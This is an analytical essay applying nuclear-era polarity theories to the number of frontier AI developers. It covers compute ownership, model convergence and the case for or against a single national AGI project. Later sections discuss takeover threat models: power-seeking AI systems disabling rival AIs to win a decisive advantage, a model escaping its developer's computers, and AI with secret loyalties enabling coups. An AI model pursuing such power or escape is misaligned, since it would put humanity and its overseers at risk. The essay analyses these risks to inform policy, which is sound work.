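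Waltz's argument rests on secure retaliation, also called second-strike capability, which means that enough weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker's cities in return. The mere possibility of this is enough to deter an attacker, because it could lose everything. Waltz also calls conventional weapons relative, because an army is strong or weak compared with its opponent's, so states have to keep measuring themselves against one another. He calls nuclear weapons absolute, because once a state can retaliate, more warheads add nothing to its security. The arms race could therefore stop in principle. Waltz admitted that the superpowers had kept building warheads anyway, and looked for the reasons inside each country.

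The political scientist Scott Sagan answered that armies and bureaucracies control nuclear weapons and don't behave like the calculating states in Waltz's theory. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Sagan expected military organisations to act in only "boundedly rational" ways that would lead to deterrence failures and deliberate or accidental nuclear war. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it finishes its first weapons, particularly where civilians don't firmly control the military. A new nuclear state may also leave its weapons vulnerable to a first strike, which makes a crisis more dangerous. Accidents and unauthorised use are further risks.

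Sagan found many near misses in the American archives while researching *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them before take-off.

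Waltz and Sagan can both be right, because they are concerned with different effects. If nine states have nuclear weapons and a tenth gets them, there are nine new pairs in which each side can deter the other, which is Waltz's concern, and one new organisation that can have an accident, which is Sagan's. The record hasn't settled which effect is larger. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The fighting stayed limited, which fits Waltz's theory to some extent, but it happened even though both states should have been very afraid of escalation.

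The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 45% chance of going eighty years without one. The record is consistent with Waltz's view that the danger is close to zero, but also with a danger that nobody should accept.

### Which mechanisms apply to AI developers

Polarity theories apply most directly if states are the actors and AI is one source of their power. In that case, a new American AI company doesn't change the number of poles. If the question is how companies behave, only some of the theories' mechanisms apply, because the others depend on armies.

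Deutsch and Singer's argument about divided attention partly applies to AI developers. A company or government with ten rivals can't follow each of them as closely as it could follow one, so it is more likely to miss a secret training run. But their argument that divided attention slows arms races depends on weapons aimed at one rival being unavailable against another, and a company can use a better AI model to compete with every rival at once. Developers are also all building at the same time, and divided attention doesn't slow that kind of race even among states.

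Waltz's argument about miscalculation applies better to AI developers. They can't test one another's unreleased models, so each extra rival is another whose capabilities they might misjudge. Passing the burden also has a close equivalent among developers. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, each of ten companies can wait for another to pay for studying it, whereas if there were only two, each would know that the other might not pay.

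Waltz's preference for two powers doesn't follow for AI developers, though, because it depends on overreaction doing little harm. Between superpowers, overreaction mostly meant buying unneeded weapons. Between two AI developers, it could mean rushing to match every release and skipping tests to do so. If a hastily released system can cause a catastrophe, overreaction is no longer the smaller danger. Even if two developers behaved as Waltz describes, they might not be safer than a larger number.

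The idea of rival camps may be the most relevant, since developers can form camps without any change in N. Suppose the American developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list acted as one bloc, the Chinese developers acted as another, and the French and Saudi developers stayed independent. The twelve developers would then form four poles, and Wayman's index would be 0.33 instead of 1. American chip controls and accusations of distillation push developers towards such blocs. A pact to slow down that includes only American companies might do so too, although it is meant to reduce danger and contains no promise of mutual defence.

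Some companies still have ties across these divisions. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic but also rents it a data centre. Hugging Face, an American company, turned to a Chinese model when American ones refused its requests. Deutsch and Singer would expect such ties to soften rivalries. But Wayman warned that ties can be exploited, and a company or country that supplies its rival can threaten to stop.

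Other mechanisms have no good equivalent among companies. Austria-Hungary could drag Germany into war because Germany had to keep its ally alive, but OpenAI has no duty to defend Google. In Copeland's theory, a declining power could hope to save itself by conquering its rival. A company that is falling behind can't do that, though it could rush out a risky model, which is a different danger. Developers also enter and leave the field far more easily than great powers do, so their number can change within months. If Bueno de Mesquita is right that change creates the uncertainty, this turnover may be more dangerous than any particular number of developers.

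The largest difference between nuclear powers and AI developers is secure retaliation, the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Much of the Cold War's peace may have depended on it, and a developer that loses a race has nothing like it. AI capability is also relative in Waltz's sense, because its value depends on what rivals have, so there is no obvious point at which a state or company has enough. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence if it helped one state find and destroy another's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

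In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a substitute in which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, for instance with cyberattacks on its data centres. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds and so depends on guessing how close the rival is. Sabotage therefore resembles the preventive strikes that Sagan feared, and with each additional state that has an AI project, the others have to guess at the progress of one more rival.

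## Developers that are unequal and strong in different things

Counting great powers or AI developers requires deciding which candidates are strong enough to include. This is easy if strength is a single quantity. But a developer can have many chips and few good researchers, or the reverse, and then the count depends on how much strength in one makes up for weakness in the other.

A developer's AI capability has at least six parts: the chips it owns, the compute it can use (including on rented chips), its research skill (how much ability it gets from a given amount of compute), data to train on, products that bring in users and money, and access to government, including contracts, permits and export licences. A developer can be strong in some of these and weak in others. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was at the top of a popular ranking, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company the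 same month.

### Whether power can be added up

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz argues that the parts of a state's power can't be weighed separately, because states have to look after themselves and use all their capabilities together to do so. A state's rank therefore depends on how it scores on population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength, and political stability and competence. He gives no formula for combining the scores, which leaves open whether a great power has to do well on every item or can make up for a low score on one with a very high score on another. He considers common sense enough to identify the great powers of a period.

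David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), took nearly the opposite view. He treats power as getting someone to do what they wouldn't otherwise do, so a claim about power has to specify who is influencing whom, and to do what. Nuclear bombers may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use for quickly rescuing the Pueblo, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. An asset can even become a liability, since a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose. Baldwin suggests that when a strong country fails, its resources may have been wrong for the task, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. People tend to say instead that it had good cards and played them badly.

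Baldwin's main reason for not adding up power is that politics has nothing like money. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, because both have a price, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange that ability for leadership of the developing world. Some political resources are more fungible, or freely exchangeable, than others, but Baldwin thinks none comes close to money. He concludes that the idea of one overall power structure, unrelated to any particular issue, is "virtually meaningless", and that scholars should study the distribution of many different resources. He doesn't object to generalising about a broad area, as long as people are more sceptical of generalisations that cover broader areas.

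Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*, applies this to polarity, which he says assumes that different resources can be combined into one total. In *Power analysis*, Guzzini (2010) also describes the reply from realists, the school to which Waltz belongs, that diplomats have repeatedly found a working measure of power. Guzzini answers that such a measure is a convention, which lasts only while people agree on it. Compute thresholds for AI are similar, since regulators can agree to count FLOP without agreeing that FLOP measure everything important about a developer.

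One state may also lead in everything. Wohlforth argued that the United States was the world's single dominant power because it led in economic, military, technological and geopolitical strength. If that is right, the United States ranks first however these components are weighted. Guzzini objects that even then the value of a resource depends on the relationship between the countries involved, since a country can't use its army against its friends as it can against its enemies.

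Some writers close to Waltz have accepted part of the criticism. Guzzini counts Buzan, Jones and Little, who wrote *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), among the realists who accept that power can be specific to an issue, which means splitting it into parts and asking how each part is distributed. Donnelly is much harsher in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* (2023), where he argues that counting great powers is about as useful as describing a society's distribution of wealth by its number of billionaires.

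Baldwin's argument is weaker for AI companies than for states, because companies can use money to convert one strength into another. A developer that lacks chips can rent them, and one that lacks researchers can try to hire them. It therefore makes more sense to add up a developer's strengths than a country's. But a new data centre takes time to build, and money can't always buy a licence that a government refuses to grant. These deals also make any count of frontier developers less stable, because a single contract can change which developers qualify.

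### A worked example

Suppose we score three developers from 0 to 10 for compute and research skill, and count a developer if it reaches 6.

| Developer | Compute | Research skill | Average | Weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Number at 6 or above | | | 3 | 1 |

There are three frontier developers if we use the average and only one if we use the weaker score. Using the average assumes that extra compute can make up for a lack of skill, while using the weaker score assumes that A's spare chips are useless without people who know how to use them. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so one compromise is to multiply the two scores and take the square root. A and B then both score exactly 6, so a tiny error decides whether each of them counts.

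Even the count of three holds only if the weights are nearly equal. A drops below 6 if compute gets less than 40% of the weight, and B does if compute gets more than 60%. The leader also changes at these points. B has the highest total when the weight on compute is below 40%, C when it is between 40% and 60%, and A when it is above 60%. People could therefore agree on every score but disagree about who is ahead because they weight compute differently.

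Now suppose A rents 2 points of its compute to B.

| Developer | Compute it can use | Research skill | Average | Weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Number at 6 or above | | | 2 | 2 |

The count by weaker score rises from one to two because B now has enough compute and skill, but the count by average falls from three to two because A has given up some of the compute that made up for its lack of skill. Both counts change even though nobody has built a chip or trained a researcher. Neither changes if we score the compute each developer owns instead of the compute it can use.

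### Owners and users of computing power

The companies that own AI compute are often not the ones that use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Of the five developers known to have used the most compute at about that time, only Google DeepMind and Meta are part of these companies.

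OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major company focused on AI development that owned most of its compute. Ranking companies by the chips they own would therefore put OpenAI, the largest user of the five, near the bottom and Oracle, which mostly rents its chips out, near the top.

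Google is strong both as an owner of AI chips and as a developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of that comes from chips Google designed. Google DeepMind gets only some of these chips, because Google also needs them for its other products and rents some to other companies, including Anthropic.

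SpaceX's agreement to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic is a real example of one developer renting compute to another. The data centre has roughly 13 times the chips needed to train a model above 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A contract of this size could let a skilled team with no chips cross that threshold. This agreement didn't change the number of developers able to cross it, because Anthropic already had enough compute and SpaceXAI had enough left.

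A developer that rents compute can also lose it. Roughly three of the five could carry on without another company's chips: Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. That count is useful for judging who could resist pressure from a supplier, but it is too low for predicting who will train the next leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic each have several suppliers, and a cloud company that cut off either developer would lose a huge customer.

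### The leading models have converged

Although developers have very different amounts of compute, their best models had become similar by early 2026. Stanford HAI's 2026 report tracked scores on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers and the models receive scores much like chess ratings. In early 2023, OpenAI's top model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117. A year before the report, the top four developers were about 97 points apart. By March 2026, the gap had narrowed to 22 points, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481.

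Under the chess formula, a model with a 97-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival, ignoring ties. A model with a 22-point lead should win only about 53%, so users would hardly notice the difference.

The number of leading developers still depends on where the line is:

| Distance from the top model | Top model's expected share of votes at that distance | Developers within it |
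|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 54% | 4: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI |
| 50 points | 57% | At least 6: also ByteDance and Z.ai |
| 100 points | 64% | At least 9: also Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral |

Meta is outside all three groups. Its best model had 1,335 points, 168 behind the leader and 81 behind Mistral's best, although Meta used the fourth most compute of the developers in Epoch's estimates. Stanford HAI says Meta's score had been flat since early 2025 because the company had released few competitive models, and that newer ones might be coming. Meta was therefore a little like developer A at the time, with far more compute than you would expect from its published models.

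Stanford HAI also reports that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, a gap of 39 points. The percentage is not meaningful because the zero on Arena's rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. For the same reason, Arena scores can't be turned into shares to calculate an effective number of developers. The 39-point gap means that the American model should win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one, which is more informative than the 2.7% figure.

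The Arena ranking has other limitations. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argue that developers can test several variants of a model and publish only the best, and that training on Arena data improves Arena scores. Voters also judge ordinary answers, so a model that is much better at designing experiments may not win many more votes. Convergence on Arena is good evidence that developers are selling similar products, but weaker evidence that they are equally good at the work most relevant to catastrophe.

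Later comparisons give the gaps in months instead of points. Estimates by Amodei and Epoch from late 2026 suggest that Chinese and open-weight models were seldom more than a year behind the leaders, so several developers were still close together. But if progress speeds up, a developer can stay six months behind while the gap in ability between its models and the leader's grows. A six-month lag also matters more in a race to a final prize than in a market where customers can switch to whichever model is best this year.

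### Racing with uneven strengths

When rivals have different strengths, both can believe they are losing. If A and B in the first table each worry most about what the other does well, and give it 70% of the weight, each will score itself 5.5 and its rival 7.5. Each will then think it is 2 points behind, although their average scores are equal. If people who are behind take more risks, as one experiment tentatively suggests, both developers might cut their precautions. The opposite mistake, giving 70% of the weight to their own strengths, would be safer, because both would think they were 2 points ahead and might feel able to slow down.

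A large lead can make the leader more relaxed for another reason. Waltz argued that powerful states can wait until they know more before reacting to a possible threat, whereas a mistake could ruin a weak one. He compared them to car companies, saying that General Motors could lose money on a model for a long time but Chrysler would go bankrupt. A rich developer can likewise survive a delayed release better than one that is running out of money. But a lead can also provoke a rival that fears the lead will soon be permanent, and the formal race models differ on when each effect is stronger.

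The kind of lead probably matters too. A competitor can't quickly match a lead in chips, because it has to buy the chips and find the electricity to run them. A lead in research methods may disappear when a few people change jobs, so a developer that leads in methods has more reason to use its advantage quickly than one that leads in chips. This suggests that two developers with the same average score could behave differently, but nobody seems to have tested this.

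Specialists may also need each other. Google competes with Anthropic and Meta but rents compute to both, and SpaceXAI has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. Such a supplier has some power to block a rival. A could threaten to take back its 2 points of compute when B most needed them. Losing them would put B below the line again. This is one reason for a developer to own its chips. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in investing in their own compute.

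Dependence could also make a race a little safer by giving a supplier a stake in its rival's success. In the 2013 race model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has an equilibrium safety of 0.2 when capabilities are public and enmity is 1. If the runner-up supplies the leader's chips and would receive a fifth of the leader's prize, the runner-up's enmity falls to 0.8, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.25 without being undercut. A fixed rent wouldn't reduce enmity, because the supplier would receive the same income whoever won.

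### Shared suppliers

A chip supplier to every developer could slow all of them down, for example by halving its deliveries to each, without making any of them fall behind the others. Developers wouldn't need to trust one another or sign a pact, and an inspector would have to watch one company's sales instead of many companies' training runs. If a supplier served only some developers, cutting deliveries would make its customers fall behind the rest.

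No single cloud company supplies all the leading developers, but there are fewer suppliers further back in the supply chain. Epoch estimates that most of the compute of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle comes from Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips outside China, whoever designs them. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips. At this level of the supply chain, N is close to one even if dozens of developers are above a compute threshold.

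These companies have little reason to restrain anyone, because they sell more chips during a race. The power to use a chokepoint therefore lies mostly with governments that can give orders to the company controlling it, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports. A government may use that power to hold back its rivals but not its own companies, which changes who is ahead rather than slowing the race as a whole.

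Customers also look for ways around a chokepoint. After the United States tightened its controls, official exports of Nvidia's chips to China paused, and Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute, at least by the rated speed of its chips. But Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's AI compute had fallen over time. The controls seem to have encouraged an alternative supplier, but China still seems to have far too few chips to catch up.

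### A separate count for each danger

The worked example also shows why different dangers need different counts. A cyberattack mainly needs a model that is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and running it may take little compute, so we might count every developer with a research skill of 6 or more, which gives B and C. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, needs both good models and enough compute to run huge numbers of experiments. A developer's weaker score is therefore the better guide, and only C qualifies until A rents its chips to B.

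For biology, the relevant abilities could be different again. A model may need specialised data, and a developer can deliberately leave dangerous material out of its training. Two developers with equal compute and skill could therefore differ in how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. A count of developers relevant to this risk might also include one with a small specialised model, even if that developer is far from the general frontier.

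Suppose there are six developers. All six can build a model that is dangerous in cyberattacks, three can build one that is dangerous in biology, and two can automate most AI research. If each capable developer has an independent 2% chance of causing each disaster it could cause, the chances of at least one are:

| Danger | Developers that could cause it | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
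| Cyberattack | 6 | 11.4% |
| Biology | 3 | 5.9% |
| Automated research | 2 | 4.0% |

Using N = 6 for every danger would nearly triple the estimate for automated research. The 2% is invented, and it would surely differ between dangers too.

The counts may be closer together, because the same general improvements tend to make a model better at many things. Models are still better at some tasks than others. Stanford HAI notes that a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only about half the time. But if every developer's models share the same strengths and weaknesses, the developers would all reach each danger at about the same time, with some dangers arriving years before others. N could then be zero for one danger and six for another, and later be six for both.

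Tests have to be hard enough to tell developers apart. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents solved 93% of the problems in a cybersecurity test, up from 15% in 2024. Once the best models solve almost everything, a test can show that they have passed some level of danger, but not which of them has gone far beyond it. A count of developers based on that test would treat one that barely passed as equal to the leader.

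The risk of misuse also depends on access, so a restricted model and an open-weight model with the same abilities create different risks. A developer that never releases its most dangerous model may add little to the risk of misuse, but that model still adds to the risk of loss of control, because it could escape from the developer's own computers.

### Counting by state

A fairly even field of developers becomes very uneven when they are grouped by country, at least in compute. Epoch estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American owners. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling could be significant, but Epoch thinks it is unlikely to add the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

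China is much closer, or ahead, in other things:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | 71% of the world total, for the five largest owners alone | Just over 5%, for all companies |
| Best Arena score, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Other areas where it leads | Number of top models, high-impact patents | Publications, citations, number of patents, industrial robots |

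If we compare just the two countries' shares of compute in this table, the effective number is about 1.1, so there is hardly a second power, though there are clearly two when we compare their best models. Lynch points out that private investment understates China's spending, because the Chinese government also invests in AI through state funds. Baldwin would say that none of these measures gives the real balance between the two countries, because each is relevant to a different contest. Compute matters most for a race to train the largest model, while China's lead in industrial robots could matter more for putting AI to work in factories.

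Whether to group companies by country depends on how much control their government has over them. Suppose there are eight equal developers, five American and three Chinese. If they all act independently, both the plain count and the effective number are 8. If each government controls its own companies, the plain count is 2 and the effective number is 1.9. If only the American government takes control, the plain count is 4 but the effective number is only 2.3, because one actor has five-eighths of the capability and the other three have one-eighth each. A change in American policy could therefore lower the effective number from 8 to 2.3 with no change in the distribution of chips.

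Control can also vary with the decision. Five American companies may count as one actor in a trade dispute with China, but as five when we ask whether competition will make them skip a test. We shouldn't assume that China's companies always act together either. Epoch groups their chips under "China" because the buyers are based there, and warns that this doesn't mean the Chinese government owns the chips.

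Even a developer's country can be ambiguous. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips that an American company owns in Malaysia, the training run could be counted as Chinese, American or Malaysian, depending on whether the count goes by the chips' user, owner or location. The user's country matters most for predicting who will have the finished model, but the other two countries matter more for predicting who could stop the training, because Malaysia can regulate the data centre and the United States can refuse a licence for the chips.

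## Having one project instead of several

If a government takes control of every frontier developer in its country, the number of developers there falls to one. Going from two to one is a bigger change than going from five to four, because the last developer has no domestic rival to race or to check its claims. It may still be racing rivals abroad, such as those in China.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, reviews the arguments for and against merging the Western projects. Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect is very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

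### When a leader can pull away

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A developer with this advantage could stop everyone else from catching up, leaving one frontier developer no matter how many there were before. The advantage could come from a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the first developer to automate research speeds up before its rivals do.

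In a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first powerful AI would end up as the only one. Their actors are AI systems that seek power for themselves, though much of the reasoning would also apply to a government or company with an obedient AI. By an attack they mean anything that permanently disables a rival with no defence ready. The first AI can win if

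attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. The time an AI needs to become powerful in the first place drops out, because both have to go through it.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI is 15 days behind. The second AI has its defence ready after 18 days and survives. With moderate uncertainty about all three durations, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the first AI about a 0.3% chance of winning. Doubling only the lag, to 30 days, raises that chance to 75%.

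Extra developers tend to shorten the lag by filling the gaps between existing developers. In the 2013 race model, the average gap between the two strongest teams is twice as large with two teams as with five. If lags behaved the same way, cutting the number of developers from five to two could raise the figure in this example from 0.3% to 75%.

A leader that can attack may still choose not to. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0.2. It should attack if its chance of success is above 50%. If weak retaliation raises the value of a failed attack to 0.55, the threshold falls to about 11%. Extra rivals discourage an attack because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has an independent 80% chance against each, its chance of defeating four is only 41%. That protection disappears if all four have the same weakness.

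Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of sharing our values. If there is only one, we have a 10% chance that it shares them. If there are a hundred, about ten would share them, and people might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. This assumes that the systems' values are fairly independent. If all hundred came from the same training methods, they might all share our values or all lack them. Even if ten did share our values, one hostile superintelligence among the other ninety might be enough to kill everyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in wars between AIs, and that having only one superintelligence might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

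Governments could try to stop a leader from gaining a decisive advantage without merging developers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses AI, cheap public access to models close to its best, and requiring it to sell rivals the parameters of slightly older models. The last rule would cover models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best, a measure that counts better methods as extra compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply that growth by 1.8 to 5.3, a tenfold gap is about 8 to 13 months of progress. The leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, so the rule would affect only a leader that had already begun to pull away. Each sale would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

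Some people expect training to become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second project can be profitable if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. This rule is too simple because competition lowers prices, which can reduce total revenue. Suppose each project costs 100 and a monopoly would earn 220. Two projects splitting that revenue equally would each earn 110 and make a profit. But if competition reduced the total to 180, each would earn 90 and make a loss. Rising costs could therefore leave room for fewer projects than the rule suggests, though not necessarily for only one.

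### Racing at home and abroad

Hadshar and Davidson think that ending the race between domestic developers would improve safety, but possibly only a little. Teams within a single project could still race one another, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition can also encourage safety when companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or sell to customers who want safer products and can recognise them.

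The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, the five American developers with known figures together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. At past growth rates, increasing training compute by that factor would produce a one-time gain of about five to seven months of progress.

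Hadshar and Davidson expect China to merge its own projects in response and cancel much of the gain. China probably couldn't do this through computing power alone, since all Chinese companies together were known to own less of it at the end of 2025 than OpenAI was using. China could also respond by trying harder to steal the American models, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips from TSMC. A single project would also make it easier for a rival state to decide what to sabotage.

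The American project could lose time to bureaucracy, and having fewer independent teams could mean fewer new ideas. A slower project would use up the lead that was supposed to make a pause possible, although some people would welcome the slower pace. Even if the lead survived, politics might prevent the pause, because a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it hard to explain why the project should stop once it was ahead.

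### One place to secure

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection. Suppose five projects each have an independent 5% chance of having a model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 23%, so a single project could be more than four times as likely to have a model stolen as each of the five and still be slightly safer than the five together.

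A single project might be easier to steal from, because it would be a far more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to face more serious attacks, and to face them earlier, which would leave less time to prepare. It would also give spies more ways in if it employed more people in more buildings than the separate projects had.

They conclude that a merger is more likely to keep models away from criminals and minor states than from China. Better security stops weaker attackers, but China has the skill to get past strong defences and would have more reason to try. Governments could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, so a merger isn't the only way to get good security.

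### Unchecked power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about what a single project could do with its power. It would have more resources than any of several competing projects, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Five projects with similar models would find it hard to withhold their best systems, since any of them could make money by selling access first. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, for example, undercut the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI had put on similar models. The release may have been bad for security, but the same competitive pressure gives people access to AI for science, law and politics.

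A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, because a president has time to deal closely with only a few organisations. With only one project, it would be harder for the project and the government to check each other.

AI could also make it easier for a small group to take over a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that a country's production and military strength may stop depending on its population, so that rulers no longer need ordinary people's cooperation. Hadshar and Davidson also warn of secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve its owner or the public but serves someone else. With fewer independent experts able to examine the AI, such a loyalty could be easier to hide.

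Having several developers doesn't remove all of this danger. In Carvalho's scenario, competition between countries leads governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. A few giant companies then absorb other industries and become part of the security state. He considers competition policy a critical tool against this, but says rulers could stop needing the public even if smaller companies could easily catch up with the leaders. Several developers would therefore protect better against a single dictator than against a small elite that shared power.

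A well-designed project could limit some of the harm. For instance, it could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop it from lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would be enough, because nobody has explained what would make the project obey these limits once it was powerful enough to ignore them. If the project abused its customers, they would have no rival developer to switch to, so the limits would last only as long as someone enforced them.

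Outsiders would also find a single project harder to judge, because they would have no other project to compare it with. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of several years of its models' progress. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said this was more than Anthropic had shared.

Independent evaluators could partly replace rivals as a check on a single project. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from the nonprofit METR received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and could publish without prior approval apart from limited redactions. A national project could admit people on similar terms. But it might classify their findings, and they would have no comparable developer to measure the project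 against.

Whether one project is better than several depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose merging the projects would cut that risk by a quarter but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 5 percentage points. If the risk of losing control starts at 8%, the merger reduces it by 2 points, which is worthwhile only if losing control is more than 2.5 times as bad as the dictatorship. If the risk starts at 40%, the merger reduces it by 10 points, which is worthwhile if losing control is more than half as bad. Hadshar and Davidson put the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, and they list this among the reasons their best guess could be wrong.

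### Four ways to reduce the number

How each design affects N depends on where we count. The table extends the earlier example of eight equal developers, five American and three Chinese. It assumes that combined or licensed developers take over the capability of those that disappear.

| Design | Developers in the US | Developers in the world | Effective number in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 8 | 8 |
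| American national project | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| National projects in both countries | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| International project without China | 1, shared with allies | 4 | 2.3 |
| International project with China | 1, shared with everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Merger of two American companies | 4 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Licences for three American companies | 3 | 6 | 5.6 |

A national project ends the race between domestic developers and gives the government the most control, so it creates the greatest danger of a coup in that country. It doesn't end the international race. If China responds with its own project, each government has a single obvious rival and may react to every rumour about it. Hadshar and Davidson describe a milder version, in which the central project only trains base models and tests their safety. Private companies then adapt models close to the best ones and sell them. There would be one developer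 for the most dangerous training runs, but there could still be many for products.

An international project reduces the number of countries racing, and it can make seizing power harder if no single government controls it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, discusses whether to have such a project and how best to design it. A Forethought podcast compares a project led by the United Nations with one run by a single government, private companies or a coalition. It also discusses treating AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, on the model of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment. The same rule in an AGI project would help persuade the United States to join, but it would also give the most control to the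 country with the most chips.

The voting rules would matter a great deal if the project gained a decisive advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice, without anyone having planned it, if AI then improved itself fast enough. A project that included every country would also have no independent rival to notice its mistakes. One that excluded China would have a rival, but the race with China would continue. A project including every country looked unlikely in late 2026, since Trump had rejected calls to work with China even on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

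A merger of companies changes N much less, and its effect depends on who merges. In Epoch AI's figures for five developers, the effective number was 4.5. Merging the two largest users of computing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would reduce it to 2.7, and the new company would have 2.8 times as much computing as its nearest rival. Merging the two smallest, Meta and SpaceXAI, would reduce it only to 3.9, and the new company would roughly match Google DeepMind. Both mergers would leave four developers, but the first would make a runaway leader more likely, while the second would add a strong competitor near the top. In both cases, private owners would keep control and the public would gain no new power over them.

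With a small licensed group, a government lets only a few companies train the most powerful models and can withdraw the licence of any that breaks the rules. The government can still compare the companies with one another, which it couldn't do with a single project. The main risk is regulatory capture. The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 look a little like such a group. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, internal and external checks on those controls, and oversight by a board committee at each company. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies that didn't sign can still train whatever they like, so the accord doesn't change the number of frontier developers.

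### Whether AI-assisted research is widening leads

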